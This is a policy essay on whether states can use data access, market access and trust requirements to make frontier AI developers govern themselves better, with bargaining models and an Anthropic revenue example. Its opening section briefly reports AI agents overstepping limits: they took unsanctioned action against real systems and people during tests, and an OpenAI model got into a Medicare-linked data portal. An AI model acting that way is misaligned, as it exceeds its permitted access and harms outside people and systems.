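# Can States Use Data Access and Trust Requirements to Change How AI Developers Are Governed?

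## The argument and what it assumes

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write text and software, analyse data and carry out tasks on a computer. The companies that train these models, called frontier developers, are nearly all American or Chinese. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for developing and running frontier AI and produce all fifty of the top-ranked models. France has Mistral AI and Canada has Cohere, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) places both below the frontier, based on the estimated computing power used to train their models. Almost everyone else reaches frontier models through cloud services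 and programming interfaces, which let a customer's software send requests to a model running on someone else's machines.

Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance—Part 1*, turned this division of labour into a distinction between countries. A developer state is one where companies build frontier models. A deployer state mainly uses models from abroad, which its own businesses adapt to particular jobs. The United States and China are both developer and deployer states, since their businesses use AI too, and some countries fall in between because they host firms that heavily modify foreign models. A middle power is an advanced or large economy other than the United States and China, such as Australia, Japan or Brazil. A developer's home state is where it is based and whose law it must obey first.

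Governments in deployer states have two main reasons for wanting a say in how a developer runs itself. One is that developers settle many of a model's dangerous properties before anyone abroad has access to it. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce it depends on the training data and safety tuning, but a user may then produce it in any country the model reaches. The other reason is that some harm starts before a product goes on sale. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers published accounts of AI agents (models that act on computers with little supervision) taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. Refusing to buy a developer's products doesn't protect a country from an agent that reaches its websites over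 the internet. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public healthcare system, in this way.

The other reason is dependence. Australians rank 11th in the world on Microsoft's measure of AI use, according to Perth USAsia Centre's *AI in Australia's interests*, but they had no domestic alternative when US export controls removed one of Anthropic's models in 2026. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Five decisions that will define Australia's AI future* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese warning against "subcontracting our sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies". Xinhua's *AI transforming foundations of global power* (2026) reports that his foreign minister, Penny Wong, told parliament in November 2026 that the race to build frontier AI should not reward "speed over prudence", and that Australia welcomed investment on "terms that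 work for all Australians". These two concerns conflict, because a government that fears losing access to a model is badly placed to threaten its supplier with refusal.

"Good governance" of a developer covers safety testing, incident reporting, security, outside oversight and lawful use of data. It excludes tax, jobs and data centres' electricity use, although governments bargain over those too and may trade one for another. Few deployer states have turned these governance goals into legal duties. Schwab and colleagues examined rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, counting the European Union as one, and found that only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. As of the end of July 2026, no jurisdiction in their sample outside the EU had legally required any model developer to have its models evaluated.

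### What a state can hold back

A data access condition lets a company use a country's data only if the company meets stated terms. In July 2026, the Australian government announced in the Prime Minister's *AI in Australia's interests* that no company should train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control. This was a statement of intent, and the government expected to legislate its wider AI standards in early 2027.

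A market access condition lets a company sell or operate in a country only if it meets stated terms. Albanese announced one in November 2026 in response to the Medicare breach. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that frontier AI companies operating in Australia would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and notify the government rapidly of incidents. A new regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that failed to comply.

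A trust requirement is a demand that a supplier show a country it is reliable, through inspection, testing, reporting or restructuring. Hacker and colleagues describe a draft EU certification scheme for cloud services that required providers seeking the highest grade to keep data in the EU and have their global headquarters there. The scheme was voluntary when they wrote, and officials had already softened the sovereignty demands.

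The categories overlap. Australia plans to make independent evaluation a condition of operating in the country, so this trust requirement is also a market access condition. It still helps to ask which of data, customers or official approval the state would withhold, because a developer may need one of these badly and hardly notice the loss of another.

### The six premises

The argument for using these tools is that if a developer wants something from a country, and the country supplies it only on condition of better governance, the developer will improve its governance to get it. For this to work, six things have to be true.

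1. The developer wants what the state holds. There is some evidence for this on the market side. Anthropic's stock market filing showed that about a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). But that third is the sum of every foreign market, so most single countries must account for very little of it.

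2. The state can withhold it. A law that forbids access is of little use if the developer already has the data, or if local businesses can get the model anyway. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, make the second problem worse.

3. Refusal costs the developer more than compliance. The cost of refusal is the lost business or data. The cost of compliance includes engineering work and delay, and also the likelihood that other governments will ask for the same concession once one has obtained it.

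4. Compliance changes the company and not only a local version, meaning a product altered for one country while the company's practice elsewhere stays as it was.

5. The state can check. A government needs people who can tell whether a safety test was any good, and the legal power to act on the answer. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacked power to act on its findings.

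6. The demand survives pressure from the home state. An American trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta complained about Australia's proposed AI rules in a submission urging President Trump to bring another Australian law into a trade dispute, as The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* recounts.

All six premises have to hold at once. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, all six would hold only about one time in four. They aren't really independent, though. A large market gives a government something to withhold, increases what a developer loses by refusing, and helps pay for inspectors, so the European Union should find several of the premises easier to satisfy than Chile would.

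A state that fails to change how a developer is governed can still gain something. If the developer makes only a local version, users in that country may be better protected. If the state cannot check whether the developer keeps its promise, the promise is worth less, but it is public, and a journalist or a court may later hold the company to it.

### Three levels of change

Whether a state has succeeded depends on what a developer changes in response. A developer can change its product in one country, for example by making a chatbot refuse certain requests from Australian users. It can change the product everywhere, by training its model to refuse those requests from any user. Or it can change how it develops and tests its models, for example by letting outside evaluators examine each one before release or by confining agents more tightly during tests.

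The right level depends on the harm. A change in one country may be enough for a consumer protection rule, but it would do nothing about an agent that escapes its limits during a test on another continent. The only remedy for that is for the developer to work differently.

Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about how easily a change in one country spreads to others. When the EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), made companies rebuild their systems for storing and processing data, they had no economic reason to keep weaker systems running elsewhere. This is a standard example of the Brussels Effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU because companies or other governments adopt them. Christoph (2026), one of the writers they discuss, argues that AI compliance is easier to divide by market. A developer can use the same trained model everywhere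 and supply risk assessments and disclosures only where the law demands them, which costs little because the expensive part, building the model, is already done. Iradukunda (2025) argues instead that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI becomes a worldwide baseline for the companies that sign it, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and customising a model for each market is costly.

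Both could be right, since they have different demands in mind. A developer can confine paperwork to the country that asks for it, but can't easily confine a requirement that affects training. Christoph allows an exception for frontier models if safety rules come to require changes to the model, and adds that the EU would have to specify them early enough to affect practice. So the content of a demand may matter as much as the size of the market behind it. A large economy that asks developers for documents could change how they work less than a smaller one that gets them to test differently.

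### Two versions of the argument

Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer's account, published in December 2024 as a series of posts on a University of Oxford law blog, is more cautious than the six premises might suggest. They start with enforcement. Laws such as the GDPR and the EU's AI Act apply to foreign companies that offer products in the EU, and any state may write a similar law. But a small state would have trouble enforcing it, because it usually cannot get hold of the people responsible or seize the company's assets.

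Local deployers are easier to reach. Training a foundation model takes enormous resources, but adapting one for a hospital or a bank is close to ordinary software work, and many firms can do it. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer's *Global AI Governance—Part 2* draws several consequences from this. The state can punish local firms without foreign help. Firms that obey the rules will want their competitors to obey them too, so private lawsuits can supplement the regulator's work. The regulator also competes with fewer rich companies for skilled staff. All this depends on the deployer market staying competitive, so the paper advises governments to make preventing market concentration their first priority.

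Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer (2024), in *Global AI Governance*, do not think control over deployers is enough, since deployers cannot remove every risk in a model that someone else built. Only a handful of states, which they call "regulatory oligarchs", have been able to enforce their digital rules abroad. Other states could try to build their own models or pool their buying power, with uncertain results. They recommend cooperation through the international bodies that write technical standards. Each national standards body usually has one vote and the discussion is technical, so a small country may have more influence there than it would by passing a law that applies abroad. The standards also carry legal weight, because under the AI Act a company that follows recognised ones is presumed to comply with the Act. Even so, they conclude that effective regulation of the big developers will probably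 remain the privilege of a few powerful countries.

One weakness in their argument is that they picture deployers as many modest local firms, when large American companies often stand between those firms and the developer. According to Eastmoney's report, about 47 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through distribution partners such as Amazon and Google. Such partners have more power to resist a regulator than a local software firm does, but they also tend to have offices and assets in the countries they serve, so a government can enforce fines against them.

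The Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign policy think tank, is more hopeful. Its November 2026 essay, *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media*, begins by distinguishing access to a technology from control over its development. Middle powers have little control, with only 12 per cent of AI capacity outside the United States and China. But AI companies are counting on wealthy markets such as Australia for future growth, and Australia has already shown with social media companies that a government can set conditions for operating within its borders. Local authorities can add their own requirements through zoning and permits for data centres.

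The essay's main claim is that middle powers could influence how AI companies work globally if they applied enough pressure together, because a company might dismiss one country's concerns but would struggle to dismiss those of a whole bloc. As a sign that this has begun, the essay cites a joint statement by Japan and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, on keeping a choice of technology providers. It also cites the Philippines, which declined for now to sign a deal for new data centres that would have operated under US law.

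These examples support part of the claim. The Philippines showed that a middle power can refuse Washington, at least for now, and a country with several suppliers is better able to refuse one of them. Neither case involved a developer changing how it tests or secures its models. The social media precedent concerns what companies do inside Australia, so it is evidence only of change in one country. Changing global practice depends on the bloc, whose members could all want more suppliers without agreeing on what to demand of developers.

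Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy whose criticism Schwab and colleagues summarise, doubts that the step is possible. He argues that regulation by middle powers was always a marginal way to constrain frontier development and has become counterproductive. The EU has repeatedly delayed implementing its AI Act, and enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile. He also thinks international agreements cannot bind a US government that treats control over domestic AI development as a strategic necessity. He thinks middle powers should concentrate on how their own businesses and public bodies deploy AI, where Hacker and colleagues also think these states are strongest.

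## When a threat to refuse access works

Leicht and the Lowy Institute disagree about how much pressure middle powers can put on developers. The answer depends on each side's outside option, meaning what it can do without a deal. A developer can forgo the country's customers and data. The country can use another model, build its own, or go without. The side with the better outside option loses less if talks fail, so it can ask for more.

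The economist Albert Hirschman worked out a version of this for trade in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Economists ignored the book at first but have lately returned to it (*Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*). Hirschman's "influence effect" comes from the ability to interrupt trade. If stopping trade would hurt your partner much more than you, your partner has a reason to accommodate you. His main case was Nazi Germany, which bought a large share of the exports of small south-eastern European countries, while each of them supplied only a small share of Germany's imports.

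Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished sensitivity from vulnerability in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). Sensitivity is how much a disruption hurts before you have time to adjust, and vulnerability is how much it still hurts after you have adjusted. A hospital that loses its AI model on Monday may have a terrible week, but it isn't very vulnerable if it can switch to another developer's model by Friday. Threats that have to last for months depend mainly on vulnerability.

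Unequal dependence isn't enough by itself, as the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner argued in 1988 in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*. Both sides must gain more from trading economic benefits for political concessions than from bargaining over the economic benefits alone. A country with an attractive market could use it to get lower prices or a new data centre. Suppose it instead asks for outside safety testing that would cost the developer $1 billion and that the government values at $300 million. Both would prefer a $500 million discount. So it makes sense for a government to use its bargaining power on governance only if it values the change more than the change costs the developer.

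### The developer's choice

Suppose a state demands a change in how a developer tests its models, and can enforce the demand within its borders. The developer can leave the country, build a local version, or change its practice everywhere. Each has a yearly cost:

- L is the cost of leaving. It equals s × m × R + D, where R is the developer's worldwide revenue, s is the country's share of that revenue, m is the profit lost for each dollar of revenue lost, and D is the value of the country's data to the developer.
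- F is the cost of a local version. It is mostly fixed, since the engineering work is similar for one million users or fifty million.
- G is the cost of changing practice everywhere. It includes slower releases and the chance that other governments will ask for more, minus whatever the developer gains from the change, such as fewer accidents.

The developer changes its practice everywhere only if that is the cheapest of the three:

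G < F and G < L

If this fails, the developer builds a local version when F is less than L and leaves otherwise. If G is negative, the developer gains from the change, so it had a reason to make it without a threat.

The country's share of revenue, s, affects only L. A bigger market makes a developer more reluctant to leave, but doesn't affect the choice between a local version and a worldwide change. However, a local version for a very large market might need its own servers and staff, which would raise F, and several countries with incompatible demands could make a developer pay for several local versions at once.

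### An example using Anthropic's revenue

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16,956 million in the third quarter of 2026, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. If one-third of revenue still came from outside the United States, as Eastmoney reported for 2025, foreign revenue would be about $23 billion a year. That share may have changed, since quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in the year to September 2026.

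In a hypothetical example, a country accounts for 3 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, or about $2 billion a year, and a bloc accounts for 20 per cent, or about $13.6 billion. The bloc's share is generous, because the bloc would need to make up about three-fifths of all foreign sales.

Assume also that Anthropic loses 15 cents of profit for each dollar of revenue it gives up. This is hypothetical, but it matches the company's adjusted operating margin for the quarter, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports and which leaves out stock-based pay and charitable charges. Leaving would then cost about $300 million a year for the country and $2 billion for the bloc, if their data is worth nothing. Let the cost of changing practice everywhere be $1 billion, another invented figure. The outcome depends on the cost of a local version:

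| | Local version costs $3 billion | Local version costs $500 million | Local version costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country (3% of revenue) | Anthropic leaves | Anthropic leaves | Local version |
| Bloc (20% of revenue) | Change everywhere | Local version | Local version |

If a local version is expensive, the bloc gets Anthropic to change how it works, while the small country loses the product. If a local version is cheap, Anthropic offers one to both, even though the bloc brings in nearly seven times as much revenue. The small country should welcome this, since Anthropic would otherwise leave. The bloc, however, could no longer change the company's practice even if its market were twice as large.

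Under these assumptions, if a local version is expensive, a market must provide about 10 per cent of Anthropic's revenue before a worldwide change is cheaper than leaving. That threshold depends heavily on the profit margin. An ordinary operating margin spreads the cost of research and training over all customers, but those costs don't fall when the company leaves one country. If leaving loses the company 50 cents of profit for each dollar of revenue, the threshold drops to about 3 per cent, which the small country just about reaches. Multinational customers could lower it further. Anthropic has about 250 customers that each bring in more than $10 million a year, and some of them may want a supplier that can serve all their offices.

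A shortage of computing power weakens a threat to refuse access. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the quarter on computing under short-term commitments, which it says costs significantly more than capacity booked years ahead. If it lost a country's customers, it could drop some of that capacity or use it to serve others, so leaving would cost it less than the value of the lost sales. This may change. Rijo reports that the company has signed about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Once it has to pay for data centres whether or not customers use them, almost all lost revenue will be lost profit, and a country might have more leverage over it.

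A company that leaves a country also gives up future sales there. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) points out that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on worldwide adoption of their best models. If Anthropic's revenue doubled and the cost of changing its practice stayed the same, the threshold share would halve. But the company can afford to wait, because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, about seventy times the yearly profit at stake in the bloc.

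### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that government actions and attitudes could cause lost revenue, disruption and damage to its reputation (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a warning that the company's views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

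According to *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), a newsletter article on the filing's China-related risks, the company wrote that tighter regulation in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places develop and sell their products faster. The company also wrote that China could restrict access to American models, and that the US government could repeat the export restrictions of June 2026, when Anthropic suspended two models for all customers.

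Companies have legal reasons to list every possible risk in a prospectus, so these warnings are weak evidence of how much Anthropic would give up to stay in a particular market. The warning about less regulated competitors is still relevant to the inequality. A developer that slows down its testing everywhere may lose ground to rivals in every market, while a local version puts it at a disadvantage in only one country, which raises G relative to F.

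The inequality also treats the developer as caring only about money. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, Anthropic barred businesses controlled by owners in places such as China from using its products, wherever those businesses operate. It gave up revenue partly to keep its models from serving rival militaries and intelligence services. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation and must also balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The founders will control just over half the votes on most shareholder matters after the listing. They could accept a costly demand because they agree with it, or refuse an inexpensive one on principle.

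### When the state would carry out its threat

A developer that expects a government to back down has little reason to pay for anything. Let W be what the country loses by going without the product, and A what it loses by abandoning its demand. The threat is credible only if

W < A

W depends heavily on whether rival developers accept the terms. Suppose, again with invented figures, that users in the small country gain $5 billion a year from Anthropic's models, beyond what they pay for them, and would gain $4.5 billion from the best rival's. If only Anthropic refuses, the country loses $500 million a year plus the trouble of switching. If every frontier developer refuses, it loses most of the $5 billion, with the exact amount depending on how good the open-weight models are. So a government is in a much stronger position once one good supplier has agreed.

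Whether a threat to refuse access is credible depends on the kind of harm. If a chatbot gives children dangerous advice, banning it prevents that harm within the country, so the government has a good reason to carry out the threat. But a ban doesn't stop risky tests abroad, so if the demand is about testing, the government's main reason to carry out the threat would be to make developers take the next one seriously. This is a serious problem for the argument that states can use access to change how developers are governed, because threats are often least credible when they aim to change how a developer works.

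A developer can't be sure that a state will carry out its threat. If it puts the probability at q, its expected cost of refusing is q × L. In the example, leaving the bloc (L) costs $2 billion and changing practice everywhere costs $1 billion. If a local version is too expensive, Anthropic should comply when it thinks the chance of a ban is above about 50 per cent and refuse when it thinks the chance is lower. A government can raise q by passing a law with a fixed start date and automatic penalties. The EU's repeated delays to its AI Act presumably lowered it.

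### Evasion, lobbying and delay

Besides leaving, adapting or changing everywhere, a developer can evade the rules. *AI regulation* (2025), an article by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold in *Theoretical Inquiries in Law*, describes AI regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies comply or evade. The government then steps up enforcement against the evaders or tolerates them, and companies may leave. The game can end with no regulation, with companies adapting their products to local rules, with some complying while others evade, or with withdrawal.

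Evasion can be very cheap. If a regulator has a one-in-five chance of catching a company and can fine it $400 million, evading costs $80 million on average, which is less than any option in the table above. Big fines can partly make up for weak inspection, but a regulator that can't tell whether a company has complied has little basis for fining it.

Companies can also try to change the demand. Lancieri and colleagues think Mistral partly managed this in the EU, and that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so blocked enforcement of the GDPR. Or a company can hold back its newest product, as Meta and Apple did in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. This is less drastic than leaving because the company keeps its existing sales, and the government has to explain to its own businesses why they can't have the latest model.

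The game also has an international version with four possible results: many countries keep their own rules and tolerate some evasion, governments agree on common rules, a Brussels Effect occurs, or the market splits into separate national products. The paper's example of a Brussels Effect is Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C charging ports after an EU mandate. In terms of the inequality, making two designs would presumably have cost Apple more than making one.

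They don't expect a Brussels Effect for AI in the short to medium term, because governments see AI as a matter of geopolitical competition, economic sovereignty and industrial policy. This forecast is based more on their reading of politics than on the game itself. A demand that is hard to satisfy locally could still be an exception. They expect countries to cooperate when it benefits them and to insist on their own rules for the issues they consider most important, including training data.

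## What a country's data is worth to a developer

The Anthropic example assumed that a country's data was worth nothing to the company. This is nearly true of most public text, but less so of hospital records or factory machine readings, which a developer can't copy from the web. Nobody has reliable prices for any of this data. *Data Governance Is Not Ready for AI* (Aaronson, 2024) points out that researchers and policymakers know little about the supply, demand or value of much of it, partly because the organisations that collect it disclose so little.

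What a state can get for data depends on who controls it and what the developer could use instead:

| Data | Who controls it | What a developer could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Public text, such as news and forums | Almost nobody, once it is online | Text from other countries, repeated text, synthetic text |
| Records of how local customers use a model | The developer, within contracts and privacy law | Records from customers elsewhere |
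| Specialised records, such as health, maps and science | Often a public body | Another country's records, for some purposes |
| Industrial process data | Mostly private companies | Simulations, or factories elsewhere |

### Public text

A scaling law gives a rough idea of what a country's public text is worth. Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted this formula to the results:

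loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of one. In this formula, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite training text. The last term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated B at 410.7 and β at 0.28.

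Suppose a developer has 15 trillion tokens, and 5 per cent of them come from one country. Five per cent is generous for most countries. With all the text, the data term is

410.7 / (15 trillion)^0.28 ≈ 0.0840

Without the country's text, D falls to 14.25 trillion and the term rises to about 0.0852, so the country's refusal adds about 0.0012 to the loss. A model that previously gave the correct next token a probability of 50 per cent would now give it about 49.94 per cent.

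The developer could also make up for losing the country's text by training a bigger model. The formula implies that a model with 400 billion parameters would have to be 8 per cent larger to do as well without the text, and that training it would take about 3 per cent more computing. If training cost $1 billion (an invented figure), the extra computing would cost about $30 million per model, and the larger model would also cost more to run. By comparison, the small country's market in the earlier example was worth $300 million a year in profit.

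A bloc could withhold more text. The table below shows how much the loss rises as the share of missing text grows. It uses both the original constants and those in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which fitted the same formula to a different collection of web text.

| Share of text removed | Rise in loss, 2022 constants | Rise in loss, 2023 constants |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0012 | 0.0006 |
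| 30% | 0.0088 | 0.0045 |
| 50% | 0.0180 | 0.0093 |

Removing ten times as much text does about fifteen times as much damage to the model, so countries that withhold text together do a little more damage than the total they would do separately. But even losing half the world's text would not ruin the model.

The law is more than four years old, and researchers have since corrected it. Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), partly reconstructed the original data and found that the published constants fitted it poorly. With the new constants, removing 5 per cent of the text adds about 0.0006 to the loss, half the original estimate. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered 115 data points from one of the original charts and found that the uncertainty in one of the law's exponents was more than forty times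 what Hoffmann and colleagues had reported. The main advice, to increase parameters and training text at about the same rate, still holds, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found it robust.

Extrapolation is a bigger worry, because the experiments behind the formula used at most 500 billion tokens, one-thirtieth of the amount in the example. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to small training runs and found that it predicted the loss of larger runs less accurately as the gap in computing power grew. The figures above are therefore little more than order-of-magnitude estimates.

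Developers have also moved away from the scaling law's recommended balance of about twenty tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this balance gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Many developers now train smaller models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run. This increases their demand for text, although each extra token still helps less than the one before.

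Developers have substitutes when text runs short. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as having new text, so a developer that loses 5 per cent of its text can repeat some of the rest. It can also use models to generate more. Shumailov and colleagues warned in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on other models' output lose the rarer parts of the original data and eventually produce nonsense. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in the same year that developers can avoid this by adding synthetic text to the real text instead of replacing it. A developer that has already collected most of the web is well placed to do that.

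The formula treats all tokens as interchangeable, so it leaves out differences in quality and language that matter to a government. A model learns more from a physics textbook than from the same amount of spam, so a country with unusually good publishers has more to offer per token. Language matters because a small change in average loss can hide a large loss of ability in one language. Suppose Danish makes up 0.2 per cent of the text. Removing it would raise the average loss by about 0.00005, too little to notice, but the model could become much worse at Danish. Most of that harm would fall on Danes, so Denmark would have only a weak reason to carry out a threat to withhold the text.

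A state would also struggle to withdraw text that is already public. In May 2025 Hwang and Levine wrote, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Securing Access to Foreign Data Flows for AI*, that leading developers had already used "most, if not all, publicly available data". A new law could still cover text published from now on, but other countries may weaken its effect. Aaronson reports that Japan and Singapore were so keen to encourage AI that they declared developers could scrape copyrighted articles.

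### Records of use

Conversations with a chatbot show what users want and where the model's answers fall short. Leicht told the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that American developers can use this data to make better models, which helps them extend their lead.

People produce new records whenever they use AI, so a government can cut off the supply by barring developers from training on them. Most developers would lose little without one country's records, since a Canadian programmer asks for much the same things as an American one. Where local use is distinctive, as with questions about Canadian tax law, the records mainly help the developer sell to Canadians. Their value then depends on access to the Canadian market, so the government gains little by threatening to withhold the records separately from that access.

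Researchers have studied similar pressure from the public. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways people can use their data against a technology company. They can stop supplying it, supply misleading data, or give it to a competitor. Vincent and Hecht simulated the third in another 2021 paper. In some cases, a small competitor that received data from 20 per cent of users got 80 per cent of the way to the large company's best performance.

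This result weakens the case for withholding data. If a fifth of the data provides most of the benefit, a company that loses a fifth still has enough to get most of the benefit. A country with a modest amount of data might do better to offer it to a rival developer that accepts its terms. However, the simulated systems were far simpler than frontier models, and a rival would still need the chips and engineers to use the data.

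### Health records, maps and scientific data

Public bodies often hold health records, detailed maps and scientific measurements, and many have never put them online. A government can refuse access to this unpublished data without having to track down copies online.

There is some evidence that Americans want other countries' data. Hwang and Levine argued that developers were running out of public data, and proposed that the US Trade Representative ask friendly governments to license important data for training, for uses such as industrial operations, drug development and climate prediction. New trade agreements would protect the flow of training data across borders, and the United States would get exclusive access where possible, to keep the data from China.

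A think tank's proposal doesn't show what Anthropic or Google would pay for the data, and Hwang and Levine were arguing for government action, so they had reason to stress the shortage. Their plan would also have Washington, rather than developers, bargain for the data. If Washington obtains a country's health data in return for lower tariffs, American developers get the data without changing how they work. A government that wants better testing from developers would have to insist on it in the trade talks and weigh it against what its farmers and carmakers want from the same deal.

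An exclusive licence should fetch a higher price, but it prevents the country from offering the same data to a competitor if the first developer behaves badly.

Some of these records are easier to replace than others. A developer studying a common disease can use Danish health records if Britain refuses access to its own, because the disease is much the same in both countries. A developer studying a rare disease has fewer alternatives and may need every large collection it can find. Nothing can replace a detailed map of Seoul, but a developer needs one mainly to serve people in Seoul.

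A government that licenses health records can require security measures and outside testing for any model trained on them. If a developer trains its main model on the records, those requirements apply to a product it sells everywhere. The developer would probably train a separate medical model instead and meet the requirements only for that model. This is similar to making a local version, except that the developer limits the change to one product rather than one country.

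### Factory data

Factory machines produce readings of temperature, vibration, wear and faults, and the company also knows what its engineers changed in response. Almost none of this information is on the web. Synthetic data is a weaker substitute for it than for data on mathematics or software, where a computer can check the answer. Engineers can use a simulation to look for a better way to weld a battery case, but they still have to weld a few cases and test them for leaks.

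The German engineering company Siemens expects to profit from this data. It is developing an industrial model and plans to invest more than €1 billion in industrial AI over three years, according to Forsdick (2026), in *Can Europe's industrial legacy give it an AI advantage?*. Peter Koerte, who runs one of its main businesses, told Forsdick that the model could shorten engineering work by up to 40 per cent. He also said that large language models don't work when Siemens tries them in engineering and production, because words are too imprecise. Koerte has a competing product to sell, and the 40 per cent figure is a forecast for an unfinished model.

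How Siemens gets its data is better evidence of what the data is worth. Koerte says manufacturers such as BMW won't put their data on the internet, so Siemens has to persuade them to share it. In return, they get access to the model and can ask for new uses. They still own the data, and Siemens may use it only for training. ManufacturingTomorrow's *Siemens and Machine Builders Agree on Groundbreaking Data Alliance* (2025) describes an agreement with makers of industrial machines to build the model on these terms. So companies with scarce data can get something for it. These companies asked for a useful product, and nothing in these accounts suggests they asked Siemens to change how it tests or secures its models.

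### Leicht and Caffarra on Europe's factories

A dispute began in 2026 over whether factory data gives Europe power over American developers. Leicht made his case to 80,000 Hours with the example of an automated factory that makes robots. A frontier model proposes a better way to build a component, the factory tries it, and the model uses sensor data from the trial to propose another change. Leicht thinks a factory that can do this is almost as hard to build as the model, so its owner should be able to keep a good share of the profits. He advises governments to help factories install sensors and train workers, and to avoid rules that would stop factories from sharing data with American developers.

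Leicht developed the idea in an essay called "Alliance Engine", which the economist Cristina Caffarra attacked in October. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, says Leicht wants governments to use subsidies and looser rules on industrial data to encourage joint ventures between European manufacturers and American developers. The two sides would depend on each other, so neither could take everything. She quotes him as saying that allies with manufacturing capacity can "gain leverage over America's AI industry in return".

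Caffarra thinks this misunderstands bargaining. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), she argues that profits go to whichever side has better outside options, and that a factory has none once it runs on one developer's model and computing. To be useful, the model would have to take in the company's designs, trade secrets, customer contracts, prices and correspondence. The developer might agree by contract to keep all this local and share the gains fairly, but she says long-term contracts can almost never be enforced as circumstances change. She compares the plan to app stores and search engines, where European businesses built on American platforms expecting fair terms, which didn't last.

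Economists call this a hold-up problem. Suppose a group of factories has an archive worth $100 million to a developer, and each new year of readings is worth $10 million. The factories can withhold the whole archive until they hand it over, but after that they can withhold only new readings. Doing so would cost the developer $10 million a year. If switching to another model would cost the factories $50 million, the developer can raise its prices a good deal before they leave.

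A country's bargaining power depends largely on whether its archive or its new readings are worth more. If a model can learn general lessons from twenty German factories and apply them in Ohio, Germany loses its bargaining power soon after it hands over the data. If every factory has its own machines and problems, and the model needs new readings from each, the owners keep some bargaining power. Leicht's feedback loop depends on a continuing need for new results, but he doesn't claim that the two sides would depend on each other equally. He told 80,000 Hours that the United States could cut a country off and suffer much less than that country would.

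Caffarra overstates the weakness of contracts. Companies do enforce long supply agreements, though these rarely cover everything that might happen over ten years of AI development. Her point about outside options is stronger, but it applies mainly to a factory that depends on one supplier. She herself notes that open-weight models have narrowed the gap with American frontier models and that European companies are adopting them. A factory that can switch to one of these models is in a much better position than the one she warns about.

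They also disagree about whether a specialised model can do the job. Caffarra quotes Leicht's essay as saying that "small, specialised approaches seem ineffective on cost and on quality". If so, European factories need an American frontier model and can't refuse one for long. If Koerte is right that general language models fail in engineering, Europe can use its data to build specialised models with Siemens, and American developers have more reason to ask for that data. A comparison of the two kinds of model on the same factory work would help settle this, but neither has published one.

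Even if Leicht is right, Europe may not be able to use its factories to change how developers test and secure their models. He wants Europe to use its bargaining power to get access to frontier models and a share of the growth, and a demand for safety testing would compete with those goals. Loosening data rules, as he advises, would also remove one place where a government could write in that demand.

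### Keeping control after sharing

A country cannot easily withhold data again once a developer has it. Deleting the files does not change a model already trained on them, and the influence of any one file is spread through the model's parameters. The developer may also have used the model to produce synthetic data for its successor. The dependable way to remove the data's influence is to retrain without it, which is very expensive for a frontier model.

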